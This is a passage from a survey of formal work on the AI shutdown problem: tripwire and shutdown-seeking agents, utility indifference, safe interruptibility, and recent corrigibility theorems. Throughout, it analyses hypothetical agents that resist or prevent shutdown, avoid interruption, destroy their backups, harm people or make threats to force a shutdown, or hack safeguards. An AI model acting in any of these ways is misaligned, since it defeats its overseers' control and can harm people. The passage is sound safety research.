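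Martin and colleagues call this a "tripwire mechanism", borrowing a term from Bostrom. Existing tripwires need an explicit condition that the agent must not violate, such as a ban on connecting to the internet. Designers have to specify, check and enforce this condition, and an intelligent enough agent may find a way around it. Martin and colleagues think their version could be more robust because the agent itself seeks the outcome the tripwire is meant to produce. They concede that a suicidal agent is itself a safety risk, and that giving it a relatively safe way to destroy itself is a significant design challenge.

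### What sets off the tripwire

Suppose an agent with a discount factor of 0.99 receives −0.2 at every step it works, so working forever is worth −20 in total. It receives −0.6 for each step it instead spends looking for a way to shut itself down. Searching is worthwhile only if it has more than about a 2% chance of success per step. The tripwire therefore depends on how easily the agent can shut itself down, which may have little to do with how dangerous it is. An agent that can easily reach its off switch stops at once and is useless, while one with a well-guarded switch may become dangerous in other ways long before it can reach the switch.

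The agent may also improve itself in order to die. Suppose it has no chance of ending itself now, but ten steps of self-improvement, at −0.6 each, would give it a one-half chance of doing so at each later step it spends searching for a way. This plan has a value of about −6.8, far better than −20. The agent ends itself instead of self-improving only if a way to do so becomes available first.

An agent that takes control of its own reward need not end itself if it can set that reward to 0 forever, so designers would have to keep the highest possible reward below 0.

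### Harm on the way out

In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) had already warned about agents that value shutdown too highly. If such an agent can't press its own shutdown button, it may deliberately cause harm to persuade its programmers to press it.

Penalties for harm do little to prevent this. Suppose each harmful act gives the agent in the example the lowest possible reward, −1. Doing harm repeatedly is still better for the agent than working if each act has more than about a 4% chance of making the programmers shut it down permanently.

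The agent also has a reason to prevent a restart. Universal agents count time in percepts, so this agent gains nothing from a shutdown followed by a restart. If there is a 10% chance that someone will restart it and its work will continue as before, shutdown is worth −2 instead of 0. The agent would accept a reward of −1 for one step if that step let it destroy its backups and then end itself permanently. A new copy with an empty history would not matter to it, because its own history would still end.

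### When the way out seems not to work

Theorem 8 covers AIμ, which knows exactly which actions are fatal. AIXI has to learn this, and each time it survives a danger, it becomes less confident that the danger is fatal. An agent that seeks its own death therefore becomes less inclined to use any unreliable method of achieving it.

Suppose each press of a switch has a 5% chance of ending the interaction. AIXI starts out giving equal probability to this and to the switch doing nothing. Each press takes up a step it could have spent working, so it again receives −0.6 instead of −0.2. It keeps pressing while it gives the switch more than about a 40% probability of being real, and gives up after surviving eight presses. Even if the switch is real, about two thirds of such agents survive that long and go back to work for good. A switch that is almost certain to work would avoid this problem. An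 unreliable one may lead the agent to try more drastic methods, because surviving one method does not make it doubt those it has never tried.

The proposal also depends on the death interpretation, since an agent that uses the Choquet value never strictly prefers an action certain to end the interaction. Even under the death interpretation, AIXI would seek histories after which many of its candidate programs stop, and these need not be the ones in which someone switches off its computer. Designers could instead define a death-state with a higher reward than life. They would then have to specify which events count as death, and the agent might satisfy their definition without shutting down.

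### Shutdown as the only goal

In *Shutdown-seeking AI*, Goldstein and Robinson (2024) develop a broader version of the idea, in which designers give an AI the single final goal of being shut down and place it in an "unfriendly environment" that prevents shutdown until the AI develops a dangerous capability. For example, designers worried about hacking could lock the shutdown button in a safe protected by cryptographic codes and offer the AI access in exchange for completing tasks. The AI would do the tasks unless it learned to hack, in which case it would open the safe and shut itself down.

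Locking the means of shutdown in a safe that the AI must hack to open links shutdown to a particular danger, which negative rewards alone do not do. But designers again have to decide in advance which capabilities to guard against, because learning to design weapons would not help an AI open that safe.

Goldstein and Robinson also argue that shutdown is easier to specify than a goal such as human flourishing. Designers could define it as computing use below a threshold, and reward the AI in training whenever it presses a shutdown button. But the AI might learn to value the pressing itself, and disable the button so that it could press it forever. As one possible remedy, they cite Martin and colleagues' work on negative rewards, which would build the goal more deeply into the agent. That remedy would work only if the agent adds up its rewards and counts death as 0.

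Another claimed advantage is that an AI whose goal is to shut down has less reason to keep acquiring resources. An AI whose goal is to make at least a thousand paperclips can never be completely sure that it has succeeded, so it may go on making and checking them forever. An AI that seeks shutdown can't do anything more once it has shut down, and it can't wrongly believe that it has succeeded, since by Descartes' argument anything that is thinking can be certain that it exists.

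However, before it shuts down, the AI may still see a risk that the shutdown will fail or that someone will reverse it. Goldstein and Robinson accept that an AI seeking temporary shutdown might build defences to protect itself while it is off. An AI that regarded all its copies as itself might even try to destroy the world to ensure that none survived. Goldstein and Robinson still expect simply trying to shut down to be more reliable than disempowering humanity first, because people might resist a takeover and could always let the AI shut down instead.

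They treat manipulation as a sign that designers have built the environment badly. If an AI meant to draw cute animals produces disturbing pictures to get itself shut down, its designers can change the environment and try again. They could also respond with a "slow shutdown", which leaves the AI enough computing power to stay on but not enough to speed up its shutdown. Misbehaving would then take longer to bring about shutdown than doing the work.

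This reply is convincing for disturbing pictures, but less so for irreversible harm. The threat of shutdown also can't deter this AI. People can defeat an AI that makes threats to get money by switching it off, but switching off a shutdown-seeking AI achieves its goal. If people always shut the AI down as soon as it made a credible threat, it would not need to carry out the threat, but it would also do very little work.

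Goldstein and Robinson suggest using shutdown-seeking AIs only to test the development process, then building AIs with other goals for practical use. This avoids losing useful work but removes the tripwire from the systems in use. They acknowledge that an AI with a dangerous goal might behave like a safe one during testing.

### Making the agent indifferent

Another approach is to give the agent no preference about shutdown. Soares and colleagues study an agent that acts, observes whether its programmers have pressed the shutdown button, and then acts again. Its utility function is U_N if the button isn't pressed and U_S, which rewards shutting down, if it is. The agent will use resources to prevent the press if shutdown is worth too little to it, and to cause it if shutdown is worth too much.

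No fixed payoff for shutdown keeps these incentives balanced for long. An agent that wins the lottery suddenly has more to lose, for instance. Soares and colleagues therefore add a correction to U_S that depends on the agent's first action, a:

f(a) = E[U_N | not pressed, a] − E[U_S | pressed, a]

The agent's expected utility is then the same whether or not anyone presses the button, so it will not give up any U_N to change the probability of a press. This method, called utility indifference, comes from an earlier technical report by Stuart Armstrong. The LessWrong entry *utility indifference* describes that report as the first proposal for solving the shutdown problem.

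The correction also removes any reason for the agent to keep shutdown working. Suppose the agent writes software to control heavy machinery, and making the machines stop when someone presses the shutdown button would take slightly more effort. The agent will not make that effort, because the correction compensates it for the harm the machines would do after a press.

The correction can also lead the agent to cause its own shutdown after bad luck. Suppose a coin toss gives the agent a utility of 10 for heads and 0 for tails. If the agent only watches, it expects 5. But it can build an arm that presses the shutdown button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then goes unpressed only after heads, so the expected U_N given no press is 10, and the correction makes a press worth 10 too. The agent therefore builds the arm.

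The agent plans as if nobody will ever press the button, much as an agent using the iterative value function plans as if it will live forever. If it can't reach the button, it may commit itself to destructive behaviour after any disappointing result, so that people press the button for it. Soares and colleagues think counterfactual reasoning might fix this second failure, but consider the first harder to fix.

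### Interruptions that the agent does not learn to avoid

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) considers temporary interruptions while an agent is learning. For example, an operator might take control of a robot to move it away from a cliff. If the robot treats these interventions as part of its task, it may learn to avoid them. Orseau and Armstrong therefore model an interruption as a temporary change to the agent's policy, not to its observations.

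At step t, an interruption policy chooses the action with probability θ_t × I(h), and otherwise the agent's own policy does. I(h), between 0 and 1, is how strongly the history h triggers an interruption, and θ_t limits how often interruptions occur. The agent's policy is safely interruptible if, for any I and any interruption policy, there is a sequence θ_t rising to 1 under which it becomes asymptotically optimal. Its value is compared with an optimal policy's on the histories that the interruptions produce, but both values are calculated as if no more interruptions will occur. The definition has a strong and a weak version, matching the two kinds of asymptotic optimality.

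In one example, the discount factor is 0.5 and an agent can stay still for a reward of 0.9 at every step, or 1.8 in total. It can also move back and forth between two states for a reward of 1 per step, or 2 in total. But in the second state, the operator may force it to take an action that earns 0. If this happens at least half the time, moving is worth at most 1.75. An agent that takes interruptions into account therefore stays still, while a safely interruptible agent eventually learns to prefer moving.

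Two standard learning algorithms differ in this respect. Both keep a table of estimated values Q(s, a) for taking action a in state s. After receiving a reward r and reaching a new state s′, they move the old estimate towards a target:

Q-learning: r + g × (the highest Q(s′, a′) over all actions a′)

Sarsa: r + g × Q(s′, a′), where a′ is the action that the agent actually takes next

where g is the discount factor. Q-learning's target is the same even if an interruption forces the next action, so it learns the values of the uninterrupted task and is safely interruptible. Sarsa includes forced actions in its estimates, so it learns to avoid interruptions. Orseau and Armstrong repair it by using an action drawn from the agent's own policy in the target instead of the forced one.

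These results assume a finite environment in which the agent can reach any state from any other and try every action infinitely often. They therefore exclude death-states.

Orseau and Armstrong consider AIXI a poor candidate because it may stop exploring too early. They modify an agent from Lattimore and Hutter, which acts as if it were in the first listed environment that fits its history and also explores at random. They prove that the modified agent is weakly safely interruptible in every deterministic computable environment. The upper limit on the probability of interruption at time t can rise as 1 − 1/log(t + 1). But by exploring at random, the agent will eventually try every short sequence of actions, so it faces the danger of destruction that Cohen and colleagues identified. The guarantee is also about histories that never end, so it doesn't show that the agent would accept a final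 shutdown.

Safe interruptibility conflicts with Wyeth's proposal for teaching AIXI to protect its hardware. Off-policy AIXI could learn to avoid a human operator the same way it learns to avoid a magnet that disturbs its arm.

*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) criticises safe interruptibility for requiring states that include neither the agent nor the shutdown signal. It proposes changing the reward instead of the policy, with a construction that applies to any goal and still works if the agent is aware that it exists.

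### Formal results since 2024

Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, proves that agents satisfying some apparently harmless conditions will often try to prevent or cause the pressing of their shutdown button, even when they must give up something else to do so. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, restates the first theorem as the claim that an agent reliably prevents the press if it prefers what it expects with the button unpressed, and presses the button itself if it has the opposite preference. The death-avoiding and death-seeking versions of AIμ fit this pattern.

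One condition is that the agent doesn't care whether it has tampered with the button, only about what happens afterwards. Thorstad compares this with a dog that wants to eat something unpleasant but drops it when told to. An AI might likewise prefer to keep running unless someone asks it to stop. A request could also indicate that continuing would be harmful. These points apply to an agent that cares about people's wishes, whereas a request matters to a pure reward maximiser only as evidence about future rewards.

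Thornley has proposed agents that have preferences only between histories of the same length. Cullen and colleagues trained agents in small grid environments to collect coins while choosing at random between longer and shorter lives. The agents scored close to the maximum both for randomising and for collecting coins in whatever time they had.

Thorstad objects that such agents give up useful work. Suppose a short life yields one coin and a long one yields nine. An ordinary agent chooses the long life and collects nine coins, while an agent that chooses each length half the time averages five. With two possible lengths, the second agent still averages at least half of what the longer life yields, but the number of coins it loses grows without limit as the longer life becomes more productive.

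In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi (2025) argues that no single reward function can meet all the requirements adapted from Soares and colleagues in a broad class of environments. The agent must accept shutdown, neither prevent nor cause it, pass this behaviour on to any successors and otherwise pursue its task. In these environments, shutdown leads to a reward of 0 forever, the agent can tamper with its reward, and some catastrophes have positive rewards. Making every reward negative would break the last assumption, but the agent would then seek its own shutdown, which also violates the requirements.

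Nayebi's alternative gives the agent five separate utilities, listed here from most to least heavily weighted: deferring to people, keeping the off switch usable, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and doing the task. In the one-step version, the agent scores +1 on the first utility if it waits for a person's decision and −1 if it acts without permission or shuts itself off. The weights are far enough apart that no gain on the task can make up for this difference, so the best policy is always to wait.

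This guarantee follows almost directly from rewarding deference more than anything else. The hard part is training a system to have these utilities. Nayebi proves that the agent is unlikely to violate the safety requirements if the errors in its learned utilities and planning are small, but they must be small in every possible situation, including those that training does not cover. If an attacker can modify the agent arbitrarily, no algorithm can decide in every case whether the modified agent will ever violate the requirements, because such an algorithm would also solve the halting problem. Efficient checks are possible over a fixed number of steps.
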